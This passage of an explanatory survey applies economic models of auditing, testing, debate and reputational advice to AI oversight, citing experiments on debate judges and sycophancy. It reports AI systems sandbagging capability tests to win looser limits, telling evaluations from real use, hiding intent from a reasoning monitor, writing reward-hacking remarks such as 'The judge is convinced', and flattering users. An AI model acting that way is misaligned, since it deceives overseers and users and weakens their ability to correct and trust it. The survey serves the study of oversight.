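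The proof requires imitation to be transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Suppose instead that every system can cheat to score one level above its true level, but no higher. The overseer wants to approve levels 2 and 3 and reject level 1. If she approves every system that scores 2, level-1 systems can cheat to get approved. If she requires a score of 3, only systems at levels 2 and 3 can reach it. This rule makes the right decisions, but only because level-2 systems cheat, and no rule that kept every system honest could do the same.

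### Does testing help when abler systems are more biased?

In the sandbagging example, the overseer uses test scores to limit what a system can do. Suppose a system decides how many servers to use for a job, and the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The system knows the right number but always wants to use b more than that. A more capable system can manage more servers, and the overseer can cap the number it uses.

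If she knows b, the best limit is 1,000 − b, as long as the system could otherwise exceed it. With b = 400, the limit is 600. It takes effect whenever the job needs more than 200 servers, and such jobs need 600 on average.

Suppose there are two equally likely systems. The weak one can manage up to 800 servers and wants 100 too many. The strong one can manage 1,000 and wants 400 too many. If the overseer could tell them apart, she would limit the weak one to 800 servers and the strong one to 600. But a strong system can fail the test and get the looser limit. The table shows the typical error, in servers, under several policies.

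| Policy | Weak system | Strong system | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows which system she has | 100 | 273 | 206 |
| One limit of 708 for everybody | 121 | 281 | 216 |
| Low score: 800; high score: 600 | 100 | 297 | 221 |
| Low score: no limit; high score: 600 | 100 | 343 | 252 |

The best policy she can enforce is a single limit of 708, whatever the test result. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that the best enforceable policy ignores the test when bias rises with ability. A policy that restricts only high scorers is worse than no test, because strong systems will deliberately score low.

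The last two rows also show the value of limiting a system to what it has shown it can do. The overseer loses nothing by this if the system is really weak, and a strong system gains less by pretending to be weak.

The result reverses if the abler system is less biased. If the weak system has a bias of 400 and the strong one a bias of 100, the best limits are 600 for a low score and 900 for a high one. The strong system would gain nothing by failing the test, and the weak one would gain from the higher limit but cannot pass. The overseer does as well as if she knew which system she had, and her typical error is 204 servers, compared with 216 under a single limit. In a third case, where bias is highest at middling ability, the best policy groups the middling systems under one limit and relaxes it for systems that prove they are very able.

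Testing therefore helps in this model only if abler systems tend to be less biased, at least over some range of ability. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer knows how bias varies with ability. This is probably the hardest assumption to meet in practice. An overseer who wrongly believed that abler systems were less biased would give the loosest limits to the systems that most needed strict ones.

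### What is a penalty for an AI system?

When training an AI system, an overseer should check more often and set smaller penalties than the formula alone suggests, because a system that learns by trial and error has to experience a penalty before it can respond to it. A penalty in training is a lower reward, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI systems need not cost money and have no natural limit. The overseer could therefore set an enormous penalty and check very rarely. With g = 1, d = 0.5 and P = 9,999, the minimum audit rate is 0.02%, and she detects one lie in 10,000. If the system lies 1,000 times during training, there is about a 90% chance that she catches none of them, in which case training only rewards the lies. With P = 4 and an audit rate of 40%, she would catch about 200.

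Training can also change how easily a check detects lies. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways strategic behaviour can arise. A system may understand how its behaviour affects its later treatment, or repeated selection may produce the same pattern without any understanding, because trainers correct only the misconduct they detect. They cite a 2025 experiment in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its intent while still exploiting the task. In the earlier table, when d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the required audit rate rises from 40% to 100%, and below 0.2 a penalty of 4 cannot deter lying at any audit rate. An overseer who sets her audit rate using d at the start of training, and never updates it, may be checking far too little by the end.

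After training, a penalty might be retraining, replacement or the loss of permissions. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends Bergemann and colleagues' framework to long-term relationships, in which an overseer can use future permissions to reward or discipline current behaviour. Suppose a system values each future task with wide access at 1 and expects ten of them. Losing them all is a penalty of 10, and with g = 1 and d = 0.5 the required audit rate is about 18%. If the system is due for replacement after its current task, the penalty is zero and no audit rate is high enough. A model whose weights no longer change will respond to such a threat only if it takes future treatment into account.

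### Are evaluations hard evidence?

A passed test is hard evidence of ability only if the system could not have passed without that ability. A weak system can score high if it saw the answers in training or found a flaw in the scoring. The rule that gives high scorers more freedom then no longer protects against weak, biased systems.

How much a failed test reveals depends on how well a system can hide its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately did worse when told that a high score would lead to restrictions, and could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. They also mention attempts to reveal hidden abilities by adding a little noise to a model. A method that did this reliably would be most valuable when abler systems are more biased, because the overseer could then set separate limits instead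 of one. In the server example, it would reduce her typical error from 216 to 206.

Tests of alignment differ from tests of ability because a biased system can behave well while it is being watched. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let every system make any claim about its bias in another example, where all systems are equally able and differ only in bias. Such a claim is cheap talk, even if it is a good score on a behavioural test. The overseer in the sandbagging example learns about bias only through its assumed link with ability, so she could not use better ability tests to check whether that link exists.

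## How well do real judges decide debates?

In the theory of debate, an honest debater wins if the judge follows the rules and can check the last disputed point. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well people and language models judge actual debates. In most of these experiments, the debaters were told to win but were not trained on the judge's verdicts. The results therefore show how well judges choose between arguments, but not what training would teach the debaters to do.

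A judge can be at a disadvantage because she lacks facts or skill. An engineer who has not seen the test log lacks facts, and a debater can help by showing her the right entry. If she has all the code but cannot follow it, she lacks skill. Economic models usually cover only missing facts, because they assume an ideal Bayesian judge. A judge who lacks skill still has to recognise the better argument, which may take some of the ability she is missing.

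### What if the judge has not seen the evidence?

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two answers. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software marked as genuine. As in the 2018 digit experiment, debaters could choose which evidence to show but could not fake it. The comparison was again consultancy, this time with human consultants.

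In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions with language models as debaters. The debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in each experiment.

| Judges | Debaters or consultants | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
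|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The difference in the first row is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also added consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups did not have quite the same participants.

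GPT-4 did well as a consultant in 2023 partly because it was bad at deceiving judges. When it defended a wrong answer, judges chose that answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% when human consultants did the same. A lone consultant can therefore look safe simply because it is not yet good at deception.

The judges' mistakes fit the economic account of competition, in which a second sender supplies what the first leaves out. In 52% of the consultancies with human consultants that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not use the evidence well.

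Real judges can also be worse off for listening, unlike the judges in most economic models. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂ p, where p was the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops gets −1, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer gets about −4.3. The average score was −0.89 after human debates but −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges of consultancies were right 74% of the time, yet on average they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of the gap, and overconfidence probably explains much of the rest.

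Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasive skill helped both sides of a debate, but helped the side with the right answer more. One likely reason is that the story contained better quotes for that side.

That advantage depends on genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Debate also made up for only part of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading the story, since a language model that read it was right 92.5% of the time.

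### What if the judge has the facts but lacks the skill?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two disadvantages directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

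When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and judging alone for every judge except the weakest, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was often no better than judging alone. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also reduced the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters and so was no weaker than they were.

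Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant was about as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Judges rejected far more of the wrong choices in debate than with a consultant, but also somewhat more of the right ones. An engineer who loses much more from releasing faulty code than from delaying sound code would usually do better with debate.

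Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because half the time its judge hears only the wrong side. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This is close to how an economist would assess a mechanism, since it measures the reward for honesty instead of the judge's accuracy.

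The test of the measure used 100 school mathematics problems and a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. A small model was the judge, and stronger models, some with calculators, were the speakers.

| What the judge hears | Reward for honesty |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One speech for one side | 1.23 |
| A consultant whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

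Debate helped the judge only modestly. When both debaters spoke at the same time, these scores mean that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% without help. The judge did much worse after questioning a lone consultant than after reading one speech. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge, although the consultants also had different instructions from the other speakers.

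*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge, who saw the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison case, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

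The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score, in percentage points. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
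| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The gain in the third row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in every pair, so that alone cannot explain why debate helped in some pairs and not others. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and the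 share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, their results suggest that a company could test an AI critic on past changes before relying on it to help engineers. The company could measure whether the critic spots faults better than the engineers do alone, and whether the engineers check its claims.

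Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from three rounds over one. In theory, longer debates should help with harder questions, but the debates in these experiments were mostly exchanges of speeches, and the debaters didn't have to narrow the dispute to one small point.

A very weak judge may do better if the models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models settle their differences step by step and the judge reviews the result. With one pair of models, cooperation raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lowered it by about 3 points for two stronger judges. However, two models with a shared bias could agree on the wrong answer.

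### Can a debate correct a false belief?

Most judges of the story questions had no opinion beforehand. Engineers often have one, and a judge who starts with a false belief may dismiss the better argument.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a consultancy. Language models instructed to imitate people of different backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But many of the facts may already have been in the models' training data.

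*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. There was no hidden text, so judges could not rely on certified quotes.

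Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement is encouraging, but with about 90 judges in the debate condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Judges who were very confident after a debate were right about three quarters of the time, so an overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

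Language models gave mixed results as judges. When the judges had no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When instructions told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. But the model may have been playing a role, so this is weak evidence about how it would correct its own mistakes.

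Carro and colleagues also combined several judges. Human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%). Extra judges seem to help most when their errors differ, as with the independent signals in the economic comparison of advocates and investigators.

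### Can a little fact-checking make a judge worse?

In April 2026, an experiment with Llama models gave the judge a way to look up missing facts. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated 106 questions about three imaginary continents, with three debates for each question. Both debaters had a full description of the continent. The judge did not, but it could ask an oracle, another copy of the same model, whether the description supported a statement. The oracle had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

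| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | Smaller judge (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which covers only 39. At a rate of 1.9%, the dishonest debater would win fewer than one of 39 debates on average, so the result doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

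One of the two main ways the judges went wrong was to ask about a true statement from the honest debater and have the oracle wrongly deny it. For example, a judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said the penalty was paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". This kind of error explained about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge was right without asking questions but wrong when it asked them.

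In the other kind of error, the judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed it, the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. This explained about 80% of the smaller judge's errors of this kind.

A fully rational judge would avoid both errors. It would not change its verdict after confirming a statement that would be true whichever debater was right, and it would place only limited trust in an unreliable oracle. Suppose the judge is 95% sure that a statement is true, and the oracle answers "no" to 10% of true statements and 90% of false ones. After a "no", the statement is still about 68% likely to be true. The oracle's answers could not make a rational judge less accurate on average, because the judge could always ignore them, just as it could ignore a sender's messages.

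Extra information harmed the judge here because of the oracle's mistakes and the judge's own reasoning. In some economic models, the harm arises because senders respond by hiding more, but the debaters could not have done so here because the judge used the same finished debates whatever the number of questions. By a rough estimate, the larger judge's 7.5-point increase at two questions would still be about 3 points without the oracle's mistakes.

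The 1.9% figure is also hard to interpret because the experiment's results don't include how often a judge would pick the right answer without any debate. Some of the wrong answers may have looked implausible even without one. An engineer who can check only a few facts would do well to ask first whether the answer would change her decision.

### Will strong debaters manipulate the judge?

Critics of debate expect very capable systems to look for whatever moves the judge instead of explaining difficult truths, which would turn the debate into a contest in manipulation. Having an opponent doesn't by itself prevent this. If both debaters are equally manipulative and their tricks work as well for false answers as for true ones, the judge may do no better than chance. The result would resemble Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's toxic debates, which reveal nothing.

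One reply is that the opponent can expose manipulation. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the New York experiments and later work, the speaker accepts that a reward for winning could encourage lying, and relies on the other debater to point out the lies. The judge can also set rules of good faith and refuse to believe a debater who breaks them. This works against a false claim or a misleading quote, but less well against flattery or an emotional appeal that still affects the judge after the opponent has named it.

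Supporters also point out that when each round narrows the dispute, a debater cannot hide an inconsistency in a long speech. This leaves less room for rhetoric, but the judge still has to decide the last claim correctly.

The experiments offer some support for the optimistic view. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of defending the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found the same only on tasks where debaters could quote genuine evidence from an article hidden from the judge. On other tasks, defending the truth often helped, but the advantage did not grow with the debaters' skill. The trend is therefore best established where debaters have genuine evidence to show, and there is less reason to expect it where the judge lacks only skill.

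These tests also put little pressure on the judge. Picking the best of 16 speeches is a much weaker search for tricks than training over many thousands of debates. The models had also already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked. Training can find such strategies, at least when no opponent argues back. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a lone debater learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

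## Why do advisers tell the judge what it wants to hear?

Training on a judge's verdicts can also teach a model to agree with what the judge already believes, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Economists have long studied human advisers who do something similar. In many of their models, the adviser does not want to mislead the judge about the decision, but cares what she will think of the adviser afterwards. Economists call this reputational cheap talk. Unlike the judge in the earlier cheap-talk examples, this judge may learn the truth after she has decided.

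### Why would an unbiased adviser lie?

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist would oppose the policy too, so if she gives her honest opinion, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and discount her later advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is a mistake.

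Suppose the engineer asks a reviewer about one change today and another tomorrow. Each change is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the reviewer's reading of the code is right 75% of the time. Half of reviewers are unbiased, meaning they want what the engineer wants. The other half always want the widest release. After each report, the engineer chooses what share of users gets the change, and then everybody learns whether it was sound. Her loss is (a − θ)², where a is that share and θ is 1 for a sound change and 0 for a faulty one. Her best choice is to set a equal to the probability that the change is sound.

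Tomorrow is the last day, so reviewers no longer need to protect their reputations. Unbiased reviewers are honest, and biased ones always say "sound". After a "sound" report, the engineer releases the change to 75% of users if she is certain that the reviewer is unbiased, and to 58% if she thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be biased or unbiased. If she is certain that the reviewer is biased, she ignores the report and releases the change to 50%.

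If reviewers behaved the same way today, the engineer would revise her opinion of them as follows.

| Today's report | How the change turns out | Chance that the reviewer is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | Sound | 43% |
| "Sound" | Faulty | 20% |
| "Faulty" | Either | 100% |

Even a reviewer who correctly calls a change sound loses reputation, because biased reviewers say "sound" more often than unbiased ones do.

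When an unbiased reviewer believes today's change is sound, the engineer releases it to 58% of users if the reviewer says so, and to 25% if the reviewer falsely reports a fault. The lie raises today's expected loss by 0.222, but it also gives the reviewer a perfect reputation, which lowers tomorrow's expected loss by 0.019. The reviewer therefore does better by lying if tomorrow's decision matters more than about 12 times as much as today's.

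Once unbiased reviewers start to lie, lying becomes more attractive to them. Suppose they report a fault in 10% of the changes they believe are sound. The engineer then learns less from a "faulty" report, so a false one does less damage. A "sound" report also looks more like it came from a biased reviewer. Lying is now worthwhile if tomorrow matters about 9 times as much as today. As unbiased reviewers say "sound" less often, biased ones gain less from saying it, because it harms their reputation and the engineer hardly believes it.

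Morris proves that if the unbiased adviser cares enough about later decisions relative to today's, the judge learns nothing today in any equilibrium. The adviser's strong wish to look unbiased is self-defeating, because biased and unbiased advisers end up sending the same messages. The judge may still learn something when today's decision matters more.

Reputation also has benefits in this model. A biased adviser may tell the truth to protect its reputation, and the judge may learn which advisers to trust. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from unbiased advisers who lie, depending on the model's parameters.

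The result also depends on nobody being able to verify the advice. If advisers could prove afterwards what they had seen, concern for their reputation could keep them honest. An adviser who likes telling the truth would also be more likely to stand out from a biased one. Training an AI system to be honest for its own sake might have that effect.

### What if the adviser wants to look competent?

An adviser whom nobody suspects of bias may still worry about seeming ill-informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about appearing to have accurate information. An evaluator compares the expert's report with what happens and updates her opinion of the expert's ability.

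Suppose 90% of changes are sound, and an average reviewer reads the code correctly 75% of the time. A reviewer who sees signs of a fault should still think the change is 75% likely to be sound, because faults are rare. Reviewers are therefore most likely to be proved right if they say "sound", so they all say it whatever the code looks like, and the engineer learns nothing. In this simple version, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the share of sound changes is between 25% and 75%.

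Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when an adviser's information can take any value on a scale, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium. In their main examples, if the evaluator took reports at face value, the adviser would shift them towards what she already expected, because an extreme prediction would make it look badly informed. An evaluator who understands this can rely only on vague reports, such as whether a figure is above or below the expected one.

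*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested this kind of model in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. Some other behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied a similar idea to news in 2006. According to *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that media companies that want to seem well informed lean towards what their audiences already believe, especially if those audiences have few other sources.

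### What if the adviser is paid to agree?

In Canice Prendergast's 1993 paper "A Theory of 'Yes Men'", an employer cannot observe whether a worker's report is true. The employer can only compare the report with a manager's impression and pay the worker more when the two agree. A worker who knows something about the manager's impression therefore has a reason to repeat it.

Suppose the engineer's own impression of a change is right 70% of the time, a worker's is right 75% of the time, and sound and faulty changes are equally common. A worker who knows nothing about the engineer's impression does best to report honestly, because an honest report will match that impression 60% of the time. But if the worker overhears a remark that correctly indicates the engineer's impression 80% of the time, a report that follows the remark will match the impression 73% of the time, even when the worker's own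 impression points the other way. The worker therefore repeats what the engineer seems to think, and the engineer gets no independent opinion.

### Which motive fits a trained model?

The three motives distort different reports. If the engineer expects a change to be sound, an adviser who wants to look competent or to match her opinion will hide a fault. An adviser who fears looking biased towards release may instead invent one.

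| What the adviser wants | Which report it avoids | What the adviser's reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| To look unbiased | The one a biased adviser would give | The judge's trust in later advice |
| To look competent | The surprising one | A later comparison with the facts |
| To match the boss's view | The one the boss disagrees with | The boss's own opinion |

Prendergast's account comes closest to describing a model trained on human approval. A person who rates an answer often has only her own opinion to compare it with, and the reward follows at once. Training makes agreement more common because answers that agree with raters get higher rewards. This can happen without the model caring about its reputation or working out what the rater thinks. The comparison is weaker after training, because Prendergast's worker responds to pay, while the model may keep agreeing with users who can't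 reward it, out of something like habit.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the adviser has to care about how a later check will affect its reputation. An AI model that treats each answer separately lacks that incentive. Trainers can build the check into the reward by grading answers against known facts, but they are then rewarding accuracy directly. Even so, in the example where 90% of changes are sound, an AI model that earns a point for each correct verdict would learn to call every change sound.

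Morris's adviser lies today to influence tomorrow's decision, but Morris points out that its behaviour today does not depend on why it cares about its reputation. This account could therefore apply to a model without long-term aims, though it seems the least suitable one for such a model. If raters mark down answers that sound biased, sounding unbiased becomes part of the immediate reward, and the model could learn to avoid true statements that biased speakers also tend to make.

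### Can a judge encourage honesty by choosing between two advisers?

Trainers often ask people to choose between two answers to the same question. Hörner and Onuchic show how such a choice could lead a well-informed system to tell the truth even though its only goal is to be chosen.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots for a figure that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One chatbot, the expert, has the right source and knows the figure. The other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both know which is which, but the user thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Her own rough estimate of the figure may be off by up to 20 points either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The chatbots answer at the same time, and then she has to pick one. She wants to pick the expert, while each chatbot is trying to get picked.

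In the best equilibrium for the user, the expert gives the true figure and the quack picks one at random from 0 to 100. An answer is plausible if it is within 20 points of the user's rough idea of the figure, as the true figure always is. If the quack's answer is not plausible, she knows which chatbot is the expert. If both answers are plausible, each chatbot is still equally likely to be the expert, so neither choice is worse than the other.

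How she chooses in those cases determines what the quack will say. An answer near the middle of the range is plausible more often than one near the ends, so if she tossed a coin between plausible answers, the quack would always give a figure between 40 and 60. She can remove this advantage by favoring the answer further from the middle. The table shows how often the quack would win with three different answers.

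| Quack's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of winning with a coin toss | Chance of winning if plausible, when she favors extremes | Overall chance of winning when she favors extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 43% | 17% |
| 90 | 29% | 14% | 60% | 17% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 87% | 17% |

If the user favors extreme answers by the right amount, the quack has the same chance of winning whatever it says, so it has no reason to avoid extreme answers. The user picks the expert about 83% of the time.

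Exaggerating could make the expert's answer implausible. If the true figure is 70, the user's rough idea lies somewhere between 50 and 90, so an answer of 70 is always plausible, but an answer of 90 is plausible only half of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert always loses more from this risk than it gains by sounding more extreme. The preference for extreme answers is just strong enough to make all answers equally good for a speaker who knows nothing. The expert's knowledge then makes the truth its best answer.

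In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert's payoff is the evaluator's opinion of the expert. If the user rewarded each chatbot according to how likely she thought it was to be the expert, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward. Equal rewards would have the same effect as a coin toss, and the quack would go back to safe answers. The user can prevent this only because she picks a winner and can choose freely when she is undecided.

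### Why doesn't commitment help the user?

The user choosing between chatbots gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance, unlike an engineer who audits reports, who can gain by committing to check even when she expects honesty. Given that the expert tells the truth, the user wins exactly when the quack loses. Their game is therefore zero-sum, and the most the user can guarantee by announcing a rule beforehand is what she already gets in equilibrium. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of communicating with the two chatbots gives her a better chance of picking the expert.

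This includes longer debates, at least when speakers have no evidence to show. Letting one speaker hear the other first can even make the user less likely to pick the expert. This happens in every truthful equilibrium of that version if her rough idea is off by less than 12.5 points. One likely reason is that a quack who speaks second can give a figure close to the expert's. In Glazer and Rubinstein's debates, by contrast, the judge gained from hearing the speakers in turn because they could show real evidence.

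Commitment would help if the user could reject both chatbots. Since both know which of them is the expert, she could then design a rule that made them reveal it.

The argument is weakest when the user chooses between two plausible answers, because she has no reason either to toss a coin or to favor the extreme answer. Hörner and Onuchic partly address this with a version in which large errors in her rough idea are rarer than small ones. The quack then gives moderate answers somewhat too often, so a more extreme answer is more likely to come from the expert. She therefore has a reason to favor it, although she still picks the moderate answer when her own idea is near the middle.

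Honest reporting is also an equilibrium when both systems have imperfect information, if the weaker one sees only a blurred version of what the stronger one sees. The proof does not cover two systems that have different partial information, such as different documents on the same subject.

### What does the model predict about hallucinations?

A hallucination is a plausible answer that an AI system makes up. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, only the system without the right source hallucinates, because the other system tells the truth. In the basic version, invented figures have the same distribution as true ones, so they are not biased towards what users expect.

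The model also predicts when an uninformed system will favor moderate answers. If the true figures cluster tightly around the middle of the range, the system may avoid the ends altogether. If small errors in the user's rough idea are more common than large ones, it will use the whole range but give moderate answers more often than the true figure is moderate.

A system with a better reputation should also hallucinate answers closer to what users expect. Suppose the user thinks chatbot A is twice as likely as chatbot B to be the expert. If A is the quack, it gives only figures between 25 and 75, while B as the quack would use the whole range. A can avoid extreme figures because the user favors it when both answers are plausible. Hörner and Onuchic give no data of their own, but researchers could test this prediction by changing which brand name users see and checking whether the system's errors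 move towards what users expect. They would have to train the system under each name, since a label that only the user sees won't change a finished model's answers.

Better-informed users also learn more from the same two chatbots. A user whose rough idea is within 20 points of the true figure learns that figure for certain 65% of the time. This rises to 81% when the rough idea is within 10 points.

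### How sycophantic are real models?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched users' beliefs. Training a model on these preferences sometimes made it more sycophantic and less truthful. This fits the account in which the adviser is rewarded for agreeing. Real raters do not seem to reward surprising answers as the user in the model does.

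Later work went beyond factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

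Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one built to be less agreeable. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on such ratings would therefore reward sycophancy.

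These experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so they don't show whether people would have judged better without AI advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. Its 1,500 participants each faced 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money, updating a probability or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then made their choice.

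The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, the advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

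Advice can be slanted and still be useful. If each side had the same number of arguments, the figures above would mean the AI mentioned about three quarters of those in favor and almost half of those against. Someone who had already thought of most arguments in favor would learn mainly from the arguments against. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the gap in how often it mentioned the two kinds of argument rose to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank. Even then, participants' choices were not significantly further apart than without advice.

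The two studies' results on what users like also seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared typical sycophancy with less of it, and participants preferred the sycophantic model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared typical sycophancy with more, and their participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Both results would make sense if users liked roughly the amount that current models provide. Companies would then have little reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

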